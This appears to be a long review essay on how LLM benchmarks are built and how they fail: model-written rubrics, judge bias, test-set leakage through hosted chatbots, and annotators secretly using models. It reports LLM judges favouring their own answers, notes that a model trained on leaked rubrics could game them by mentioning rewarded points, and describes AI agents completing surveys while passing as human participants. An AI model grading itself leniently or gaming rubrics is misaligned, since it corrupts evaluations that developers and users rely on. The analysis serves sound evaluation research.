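The walking tour is an example from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) of an implicit requirement, one that the instruction doesn't state but any sensible reader would infer. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers from earlier datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The researchers then measured how often an automatic judge chose the answer people preferred.

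Ordinary judges agreed with people on only 40% to 47% of the pairs, while judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues found a 27% gap in accuracy between model-written and human-written rubrics. More computation kept improving results with the human rubrics but helped little with the model-written ones. The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but poor at inferring implicit ones.

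The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead a superficial judge. In these pairs the worse answer was, for instance, at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. People also supplied both the rubrics and the preferences, which gave human rubrics some advantage. But the annotators hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't have fitted their criteria to the preferred one.

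In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to models' tendency to emphasise length and format and to neglect feasibility and safety. Such a rubric rewards style and favours the models whose style it describes. By comparison, only 3.0% of the criteria that experts wrote for ProfBench concern style, while 62.9% concern reasoning and 34.1% concern the extraction of facts.

The survey also summarises work in which one model's rubrics were consistent with each other but differed a lot from those of other models. The criteria therefore seem to reflect the model that wrote them more than a standard that all models share. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics generated from a simple prompt.

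*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed group, gives a related reason for basing criteria on experts' work. A judge model that grades answers against AI-generated criteria may reward a style close to its own training data instead of professional merit. The benchmark therefore uses experts' criteria and also shows the judge examples of experts' grading.

Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of each rubric. The experts then developed the criteria and set their weights, at least one other expert reviewed every rubric, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. The models drafted from a reference answer that the expert had already supplied, so much of the content probably came from the expert. This is a safeguard that the walking-tour annotator didn't have, but a model that turns a long answer into 15 to 40 criteria still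 determines which parts of it earn points.

The results show no obvious advantage for the models that drafted rubrics. The Claude and GPT families did best, although no GPT model drafted rubrics, while Gemini was not among the leading families. As with RPC-Bench, finding out whether the drafts changed any model's score would require a set of rubrics that experts had written unaided.

### Judges that favour their own answers

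Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria stop judges from favouring themselves. Twelve models answered questions and then judged one another's answers, criterion by criterion. A judge that likes its own answers may simply have written better ones, so the researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed. They calculated this ratio:

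self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes)

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures less often than those of unrelated models.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a computer can check. IFEval contains instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. The third, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. These are the ratios for five of the judges:

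| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Self-preference exists, but it varies a lot between judges and tasks. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, neither of them GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio on programming was 20, but its verdicts there were 97% correct. It passed very few failures by other models, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. A model that misread a problem when it wrote a program may misread it the same way when it marks the program. That would be a repeated error more than a preference, although it would distort the score just as much.

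The HealthBench results matter most here because humans wrote the criteria. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with the majority verdict of five other judges, and self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Writing a rubric without models therefore doesn't make the grading fair. HealthBench has no correct verdicts to check against, so Pombal and colleagues had to use the majority verdict as their standard. The vote included models from each judge's own family, which makes the bias look smaller than it is.

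Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked answers against criteria. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

ProfBench could measure the problem more directly because experts had marked the same answers. For each of the three answering models, Wang and colleagues calculated how far a judge's average mark was above or below the experts' average. The judge's bias index is the highest of these three differences minus the lowest. A judge that overrates one model by 3 points and underrates another by 1 has an index of 4 points, while a judge that is equally lenient to all three has an index of zero. By choosing a suitable judge, they kept the index at or below 1 point. They also found that more reasoning generally made judges agree better with people but increased their bias, mostly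 towards answers from OpenAI's o3.

A judge can also favour models trained on data it produced or curated, according to earlier work cited by Pombal and colleagues. Dawei Li and colleagues named this bias preference leakage in 2025. They found it when the judge and the data generator were the same model, when one derived from the other, and when both belonged to the same family. Developers often train smaller models on text generated by a stronger one, but companies seldom disclose whose output they used, so a benchmark builder may be unable to avoid the bias.

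### The DeepResearch Bench case

All three effects could be present in DeepResearch Bench, which tests agents that search the web and write long reports. Experts proposed its 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark to explain why ProfBench relies on human-written rubrics. They say that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers, that no expert verified the criteria, and that the result was a "pervasive bias" towards Gemini. As evidence, they report that Gemini scored more than 48.5 "out of a maximum of 50" (over 97%) on each of four axes.

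The original paper confirms most of the set-up. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose the four axes themselves: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote and weighted the detailed criteria for each task. Google's Deep Research product, running on the same model, produced the reference reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which Wang and colleagues do not mention.

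The scores, however, don't have a maximum of 50. The judge gives points to both the tested report (T) and the reference report (R), and the final score is:

score = 100 × T / (T + R)

A report that matches the reference scores 50, and a better one scores higher. Gemini's overall score of 48.88 means its reports earned roughly 96% as many points as the references. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98, roughly 89% as many. OpenAI's agent scored slightly higher on instruction-following, 49.27 to 49.18, so Gemini was not "by far" the best on every axis.

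The formula also offers a simpler explanation for Gemini's score, because any system compared with its own recent work should score about 50, whatever the judge's preferences. Du and colleagues took the references from Google's product in April 2025 and collected Gemini's test reports from the same product at the end of that month. If the references had come from OpenAI's agent, OpenAI would presumably have scored about 50. Gemini's 48.88 alone is therefore little evidence of bias. It would be more useful to check whether the other agents' scores are too low.

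There are good reasons to suspect they are. Whenever the judge graded a competitor's report, it was also given one from its own model family. This is close to the direct comparison in which Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference. The criteria also reflected Gemini's judgments about what a report should contain.

But Gemini may have written the best reports. Its reports had 111 citations per task that supported their claims, compared with 41 for OpenAI's, although a Gemini model also checked the citations. Du and colleagues also had three experts per task score four agents' reports on the 50 Chinese tasks. The automatic scores matched the experts' preference in 71.3% of pairs of reports, while experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. When o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Gemini as the judge, agreement with the experts barely fell, to 70.9% and 70.8%, so the judge's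 self-preference was probably not the main reason for the ranking.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the automatic and human average scores. This is less impressive than it looks because it is based on the averages of a few agents, two of them clearly stronger than the rest, and even a plain grading prompt reached 0.989. The correlation could easily be this high even if the automatic scores unfairly favored one agent by a point or two, and Gemini led OpenAI by only 1.9 points.

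In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) share Wang and colleagues' concern about circularity. They had people write all 2,593 criteria for their benchmark of 101 research tasks, because they feared that reviewers of model-written rubrics would anchor on the drafts. The agents from Google and OpenAI still scored highest, though both met less than 68% of the criteria. That ranking supports the view that Gemini's reports were good.

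Newer results allow a comparison of the two benchmarks. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives scores for the same four agents on both. DeepResearch Bench now uses GPT-5.5 as its judge but keeps the Gemini-written references from 2025:

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench (model-written criteria and references) | ResearchRubrics (human-written criteria) |
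|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 64.92 |

Three of the four agents score well above 50, which confirms that 50 isn't the maximum. The two benchmarks rank the agents in the same order, so model-written criteria and references don't always distort a ranking. Gemini came last on both, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for ResearchRubrics. But these systems differ from those of 2025, Google's agent ran on a smaller Flash model, and agreement on four agents is weak evidence that the benchmarks would agree on agents with closer scores. LongCat's lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is only 0.3 points.

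Researchers who reuse a benchmark can lose track of where its references came from. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the references in DeepResearch Bench as "expert reference reports", although experts wrote only the tasks. Model-written references aren't limited to one benchmark or company. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), a judge in DeepConsult compares each report with a baseline, commonly one from OpenAI's Deep Research.

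### How closely generated rubrics match expert ones

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case so far for model-written rubrics. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics for a task, and a second model applies them to sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. The method keeps the rubric that best separates the strong answers from the weak ones. It then adds criteria for requirements the rubric missed, partly by generating bad answers that the rubric fails to penalise. Finally, it removes criteria that weak answers pass more often than strong ones.

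To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, answer tasks from four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. For each task, they ranked the eight answers once by the expert's rubric and once by the generated one. Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relationship:

| Benchmark | Correlation | Expert material the method could use |
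|---|---|---|
| PRBench (law and finance) | 0.516 | The expert's step-by-step reasoning |
| ProfBench (physics, finance and consulting) | 0.424 | None |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.388 | An expert's example answer |
| ACE (consumer questions) | 0.385 | None |

The average is 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method and 0.359 for GPT-5.1's unselected first drafts. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 0.428 means the two rubrics rank about 65% of answer pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%.

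That is a weak match for a single task. It may still be good enough for a whole benchmark, because errors on separate tasks can cancel out, as they seem to have done in the search rankings at TREC 2024. But errors only cancel if they vary from task to task, so adding tasks won't help if GPT-5.1 tends to leave out the same kinds of requirement every time. Two of the eight answering models were versions of GPT-5.2, and an average correlation doesn't show whether GPT-5.1's rubrics moved them up the ranking.

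The comparison also includes no second expert, so it's unclear how high the correlation could have been. Two experts who wrote rubrics for the same task would disagree about some criteria. Rubricon would be close to expert level if two experts' rubrics typically correlated at 0.5, but far from it if they correlated at 0.9.

Expert-written rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks after finding vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision, even though reviewers had approved every rubric. Model-generated rubrics also proved useful for training, as a small Qwen model trained on Rubricon's rubrics improved its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5%. Training is a less demanding use than ranking leading models, because rubrics can provide a useful training signal without being fair to every model.

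Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, and they expect this approach to save an enormous amount of time. But a reviewer who starts from a polished rubric is in the same position as the annotator with the walking tour, and the experiment didn't include expert review.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

Some problems with rubrics don't depend on who wrote them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a judge would mark a criterion as met. The classifier saw the text of the criterion, but not the question or the answer. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers; guessing would give 50%. The text also predicted verdicts on ResearchRubrics. People wrote the criteria in both benchmarks.

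This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Some criteria are hard for almost any model to meet, and others are easy. HealthBench also has negative criteria, which deduct points for mistakes. A competent model will seldom recommend a dangerous dose, so a classifier can safely predict that a criterion describing that mistake won't apply.

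Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They had a model write one answer that met a criterion and another that violated it, and gave both to the judge. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs, and passed the bad answer and failed the good one in 18%. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer unchanged, the judge changed its verdict only 17% of the time for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another.

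The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some of the failures may come from bad test material despite manual checks. Current judges would surely do better. But if a judge's scores depend more on the wording of a criterion than on the answer, they will be unreliable whether a physician or a model wrote the rubric, so banning model-drafted rubrics can't solve this problem.

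## How labelling with a hosted model can leak the test set

Annotators can leak a test item by sending it to a hosted model, even if they reject everything the model suggests. The problems described so far, in contrast, arise because annotators read the model's suggestions.

Suppose an annotator working on a chemistry benchmark pastes a question into a chatbot to check a calculation. The chatbot is a hosted model, meaning it runs on its provider's computers, and the provider stores the conversation. If its terms allow, the provider may add the conversation to the training data for a later model. When someone tests that model on the benchmark, it may get the question right because the question was in its training data, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. A labelling tool that requests a suggestion from a hosted model for every item exposes the whole test set in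 the same way.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect data leaking. Exposed data isn't always used for training, since a provider may delete a conversation or never select it, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on it. The paper points out that the usual tests for contamination check whether a model can reproduce test items, so they miss a model that has learned from an item without memorising it.

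Even a small leak can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a share f of a benchmark leaks, and a model would have scored m on those items without the leak. If training on them lets it earn a share r of the points it would have missed, its total score rises by f(1 − m)r. ProfBench limits each annotator to five tasks, or 6.25% of the benchmark. If one annotator leaked five tasks with their rubrics, a model that would have scored 60% on them could gain up to 6.25% × 40% = 2.5 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

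### What the providers' terms allow

Whether a provider may train on a conversation depends mainly on the kind of account. The table gives the default rules from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024):

| Provider and date of terms | Personal or unpaid use | Business or paid use |
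|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | May train on conversations unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on them unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic, May 2026 (personal) and November 2026 (business) | May train on conversations if the user allows it | May not train on them unless the organisation opts in |
| Google's Gemini programming interface, May 2024 | May use the text to improve its products and machine learning | Doesn't use the text to improve its products |

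Paying for an account or using an API doesn't guarantee business terms. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, data sharing is on by default for Plus and Pro subscribers as well as for free users. Under Google's 2024 terms, human reviewers could also read and annotate text sent through unpaid use of the Gemini API, but users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had the protections of paid use even when they paid nothing. Google kept the rule on unpaid use in its April 2025 terms.

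Opting out of training has gaps that an annotator could easily miss. OpenAI applies the opt-out only to new conversations, and it may still train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An annotator who corrects the chatbot's answer to a test question and then clicks thumbs-down may therefore give OpenAI both the question and the correction to train on. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy, even if the user has opted out. This could affect benchmarks of dangerous requests, whose items seem especially likely to be flagged. Both companies offer a private chat mode that they exclude from ordinary model training.

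Business accounts have exceptions too, but the organisation has to opt in. Organisations can choose to share evaluation data and text sent through the API with OpenAI, which uses them to inform future evaluation and training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a similar setting called Development Partner Mode. A benchmark builder should check these settings before sending any items, since someone else in the organisation may have switched them on for another project.

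The organiser's contract with the model provider covers only the organiser's accounts. If an annotator pastes an item into a personal account, the provider's consumer terms apply, and the organiser usually can't see whether the annotator has opted out of having their conversations used for training.

### What a question, an answer and a rubric reveal

A provider can use a test question to improve its model even without the answer. Balloccu and colleagues note that people usually send test items with instructions for the task. They cite a 2023 experiment by Zhengxiang Shi and Aldo Lipani in which further training on text with such instructions improved a model's performance, even without the correct labels. A provider could also get the answer from a stronger model or a hired expert, though it would first have to notice that the question was worth answering.

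In ordinary pre-labelling, the labelling tool sends the question to the model and gets back a draft label, but the annotator's decision normally stays in the tool. If the annotator accepts the draft, the provider's stored text contains the gold label but no sign that it is right. If the annotator rejects the draft, the provider has stored a wrong answer, and training on it would probably make the model worse at that item.

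A corrected answer reveals more than the test item alone. Annotators expose corrected answers when they ask a chatbot to improve the wording of a reference answer, or argue with the chatbot until it agrees with them. A labelling tool can do the same by including finished items as examples in its requests, or by asking a model to check completed labels. Balloccu and colleagues consider exposed labels the worst case. They found several papers whose researchers had given ChatGPT labelled examples or asked it to grade answers against a reference.

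A rubric can reveal even more. The criteria for one ProfBench chemistry task contain the answers, a volume of 0.11938 litres (±0.001) and a pH of 9.05 (±0.05). For open-ended tasks, a rubric shows which points earn credit and how much each is worth. PRBench weights its criteria from −10 to 10, so its rubrics also show which mistakes lose points, such as discussing an irrelevant section of tax law. A model trained on these rubrics could learn to mention the rewarded points and avoid the penalised ones without giving better advice on other cases. An annotator who asks a chatbot to tidy up a rubric sends all of this information in one message.

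### Exposure in ChatGPT's first year

Balloccu and colleagues tried to count the benchmark data researchers had sent to OpenAI. They found 212 relevant papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed training on conversations. This exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, the researchers had sent over 95% of the test set or the whole dataset, whichever they were using.

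The total is a rough estimate of exposure, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any of the data. When a paper didn't say how many samples its researchers had sent, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed they had sent all of them, and when it didn't say which part of a dataset they had used, the whole dataset was counted. About 94% of the samples come from datasets counted whole, and 5.6%, or roughly 264,000, come from parts that the papers identified as test or development sets. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished experiments, trial runs that researchers seldom report, and data sent through OpenAI's API before March 2023, while the company's terms still allowed training on it.

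The figures show how easily people who should know about contamination can overlook the terms. They don't measure leakage through labelling, because these researchers were mostly testing models. Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI released the ChatGPT programming interface in March 2023, but it continued until September. Many researchers said they used the website because it was free, and an annotator might use a personal account for the same reason. Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the researchers had opted out of training.

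Some of the exposed datasets were new and unpublished, so OpenAI may have been the only organisation besides the authors to have them.

### Testing a model exposes items too

One objection to keeping questions away from hosted models during labelling is that it achieves little, because testing those models means sending them the questions anyway. ProfBench supports this objection. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 answered every task, so they received all the questions, including the half that Wang and colleagues keep private.

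Grading with a hosted LLM judge can also expose the answers, because each request contains a criterion or a reference answer. Wang and colleagues compared dozens of judges, many of them hosted, but used only the public half of ProfBench. Their judges also saw each criterion without the original question, which makes a stored request somewhat less useful as training material.

Labelling with a hosted model can expose the items earlier than testing does, and the organiser has less control over it. Testing can't improve a model's score on that same test, because its training is already over, so the exposure can only affect later models. But labelling may take place months before the benchmark appears, and a model released in the meantime could have trained on the items before its first official test. An organiser who runs a test can use a business account and keep the answers on a local computer,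 but can't do this for an annotator who uses a private account.

The harm from a leak depends on what the builders plan to publish. Akyürek and colleagues released all 1,100 PRBench tasks with their rubrics, so a leak during labelling would only have exposed them earlier. A leak could destroy most of the value of a test set meant to stay private.

### Safeguards and their limits

A no-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep the text, goes further than a promise not to train on it, but it can have exceptions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* of November 2026 let it designate "Covered Models" whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety, even if the customer has a no-retention agreement. The builder therefore can't assume that no copy exists, although this exception doesn't permit training on the text.

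Running an open-weight model on the builder's own computers avoids the problem because no item has to be sent elsewhere, but the model has to be good enough. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tied with the best proprietary model as a judge, at less than 2% of the cost. It scored 54.9% at writing the reports, compared with 65.9% for GPT-5. A local model may therefore be a better choice for checking and grading than for drafting expert answers. Running a model locally doesn't reduce anchoring, and using an open model through another company's website still exposes the text to that company.

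Private test sets protect against another kind of leak, in which developers train on the published files. Wang and colleagues keep half of ProfBench private, while Akyürek and colleagues hold out additional PRBench items to monitor contamination. If a new model does much better on the public items than on equally difficult private ones, its developer may have trained on the public ones.

With few tasks, this comparison detects only large leaks. Suppose each half has 40 tasks, and a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The model's average on each half then has a standard error of 20/√40, or about 3.2 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

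Comparing scores on the two halves also can't reliably detect leakage through labelling, because the annotators worked on both. If they leaked similar numbers of items from each half, the model's score would rise by about the same amount on both, leaving no gap. A private half therefore needs protection during labelling as well as after the benchmark is released.

Canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that builders put in a benchmark's files, have a similar weakness. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it, and researchers can check whether a model can reproduce it. This works reasonably well for copies of the files on the web, as long as developers cooperate. But an annotator who copies a single question into a chatbot will leave the string behind. The provider would then have to recognise the question itself, which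 Balloccu and colleagues doubt is possible at scale because people surround test items with instructions and sometimes reword them.

### Restrictions on building competing models

Builders may also have a contractual reason to avoid hosted models. Anthropic's commercial terms give customers ownership of their outputs but forbid them to use its services to build a competing product, which includes training competing models. Google's 2024 terms prohibited using the Gemini interface to develop competing models.

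These restrictions have already influenced how people make training data. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers that NVIDIA had people rate to train reward models. The paper notes that such terms create a legal risk for companies that train their own models on another provider's outputs. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The team kept the users' messages but removed the chatbot's replies, and in longer conversations replaced them with replies from an NVIDIA model.

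Neither the Anthropic clause nor the Google one mentions evaluation data, so it is less clear how far the restrictions apply to it. If a university uses a hosted model to label a test set and nobody trains on the result, the university does not seem to have built a competing product. A company that uses the same test set to choose between versions of its own chatbot is closer to breaking the restrictions, especially under Google's wording, because testing is part of developing a model.

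NVIDIA seems to have been less strict with evaluation data, since ProfBench includes answers from o3 and Grok 4. But those answers are only there to be graded, and the annotators wrote the rubrics themselves. Who wrote the rubrics could matter later, because developers can also use rubrics to train models, and Wang and colleagues present ProfBench partly as a step towards such training on professional tasks. If a hosted model had drafted the rubrics, a company would have to consider whether the provider's terms allowed it to train on them.

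## Annotators who use models without saying so

A ban on language models protects a benchmark only if annotators follow it. An organiser who hires annotators remotely usually sees the finished labels but not how they were made. Annotators can also break a ban by accident. ProfBench's annotators, for example, could search the internet, and search engines now often show a model-written answer above the results.

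Pay gives annotators a reason to deliberately break a ban on using models. Someone paid a fixed sum per task can double their hourly earnings by working twice as fast. Arends and Cleary report that Mindrift, a company that recruits people to help train AI, pays for each accurately completed task, and that workers may wait weeks or months for one. In a survey of US data workers published by the union CWA, the median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% received pay for time spent waiting for tasks. Many annotators also had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short for accurate work.

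Speed probably isn't the only motive. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), people who seemed to use a model spent a median of about ten minutes on a survey, compared with about six for others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people may want to save mental effort or improve their English. A registered trial with about 3,000 participants, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), may help to separate these motives. It runs until the end of December 2026.

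### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of language-model use on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as model-written, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. The workers' keystrokes supported the classifier, which classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written. With so few summaries, the true share could easily have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%.

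Veselovsky and others then repeated the task on Prolific, a similar website aimed at researchers, and published the results in 2025 in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The classifier's estimate of language-model use was 33% to 35% among 161 people. In a larger experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 27.6% without restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked people not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image, so there was no text to copy. Disabling copy and paste also reduced use, but asking people to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference.

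Newer studies on Prolific found less use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on three studies run between May and July 2025 with 928 participants. The researchers flagged people who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys to have typed their answers, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. About 9% of participants submitted answers that appeared to come from a chatbot or other outside source, despite measures to deter this.

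Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They mainly flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of participants in the basic version on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The share on Prolific was 2% for a survey twice as long, and zero when they asked people to promise not to use AI. With only 50 people in each group, neither difference from the basic version was statistically significant.

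These figures aren't enough to conclude that model use on Prolific fell from about 30% to 8% in two years, because the tasks and detection methods differed. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, while giving an opinion about drones takes little effort. A classifier can detect chatbot text that someone retyped, but a paste log can't. The MTurk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, because 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses.

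Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they gave respondents on seven platforms tests that agents usually fail. The share who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so it should matter less for future benchmarks.

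A study funded by Prolific found even fewer agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an agent could pass as a survey participant, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers check the tool. Low figures for agents are also only partly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues point out that their own tests may miss people who use a model for some of their answers, such as annotators with a chatbot open in another tab.

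### Multiple-choice labels and expert work

Almost all of this evidence concerns written answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often annotators copy a multiple-choice label from a model, and a copied letter leaves fewer traces than a pasted paragraph. The researchers who ran the Prolific experiments expected the problem to spread to multiple-choice tasks. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether their participants had used models for such questions, but they found a hint that many hadn't. Current chatbots easily answered a simple comprehension question that only 67% of the people they flagged got right, compared with 91% of the others. Those people may have pasted chatbot text into the written answers and clicked at random elsewhere.

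An annotator who labels difficult items for a benchmark has more reason to ask a model, because random clicking would soon show up in the results. One way to look for copied labels is to compare annotators' labels with each other and with a model's. Suppose a model marks 100 comments as harmless, but some of them are sarcastic. Unaided annotators will tend to mark the same comments as harmful, while someone who copies the model will mark none. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) measures how much one annotator's labels reveal about another's once the model's labels are known. The paper uses labels from five models to simulate copying, so it addresses how to detect copying, not how common it is. The method also has few disagreements to compare if unaided annotators nearly always agree with the model.

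Some evidence suggests that experts break bans too. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its peer reviewers from using language models, all of whom had said they accepted this policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used one anyway, in 795 reviews. That was about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher, because many others were allowed some use. The detection method mostly caught careless copying, so the true number of violations was probably higher too.

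Unlike reviewers, who aren't paid per review, the contractors who train commercial models earn money from their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for AI use. An earlier case involved Scale AI, which supplies training data. Its internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc and described by Futurism, contain complaints about "GPT-generated thought processes" in a programme that was supposed to employ experts. Some people who submitted such material were still paid. These reports show that annotators use models without saying so in paid expert work, but they give no rate, and the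 work was for training, not benchmarks.

### The signs researchers rely on

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of model use. This is a share of researchers, not of annotators, and people who had met the problem may have been more likely to respond. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which didn't forbid it.)

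The 44 researchers most often mentioned unusually fast work and a style that resembled AI writing, at 64% each. Fewer noticed overly fluent or generic answers (43%), very similar answers across workers (32%) or leftover formatting symbols (32%). Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used a tool, and only five researchers used automatic detectors.

Fast work alone is a poor sign of model use. In the larger of the two experiments on summaries, people who admitted using a model took 22% less time than others, but the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer. Style is also an imperfect sign. Two researchers in that study rated every response for likely model use. They missed 11 of the 46 participants who had admitted using a model or been flagged by the logs, and suspected 6 others. Style can't help identify model use in multiple-choice labels, because the annotator writes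 no text.

Researchers also disagreed about how to respond. Of the 44, 57% excluded the affected answers, 27% kept them with a label, 25% set them aside for separate analysis, and 14% kept them without any special treatment. Some did more than one of these. 39% rejected workers' submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 30% took no action against anyone. Two benchmarks with the same rule against models could contain quite different amounts of model-influenced data, even if their annotators behaved identically.

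### Ways to enforce a ban

A clear instruction not to use models costs almost nothing and probably reduces their use. It may also work on AI agents, three of which Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused to fill in every version of the survey. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the basic version in 17 of 30 attempts but refused in all 30 when the survey included a request for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 despite that request. But an instruction does little to stop a person who has decided to ignore it. In the 2023 experiment, only 11 of the 31 participants with the clearest signs of model use admitted to it, and all of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using a model, including the five who had been flagged.

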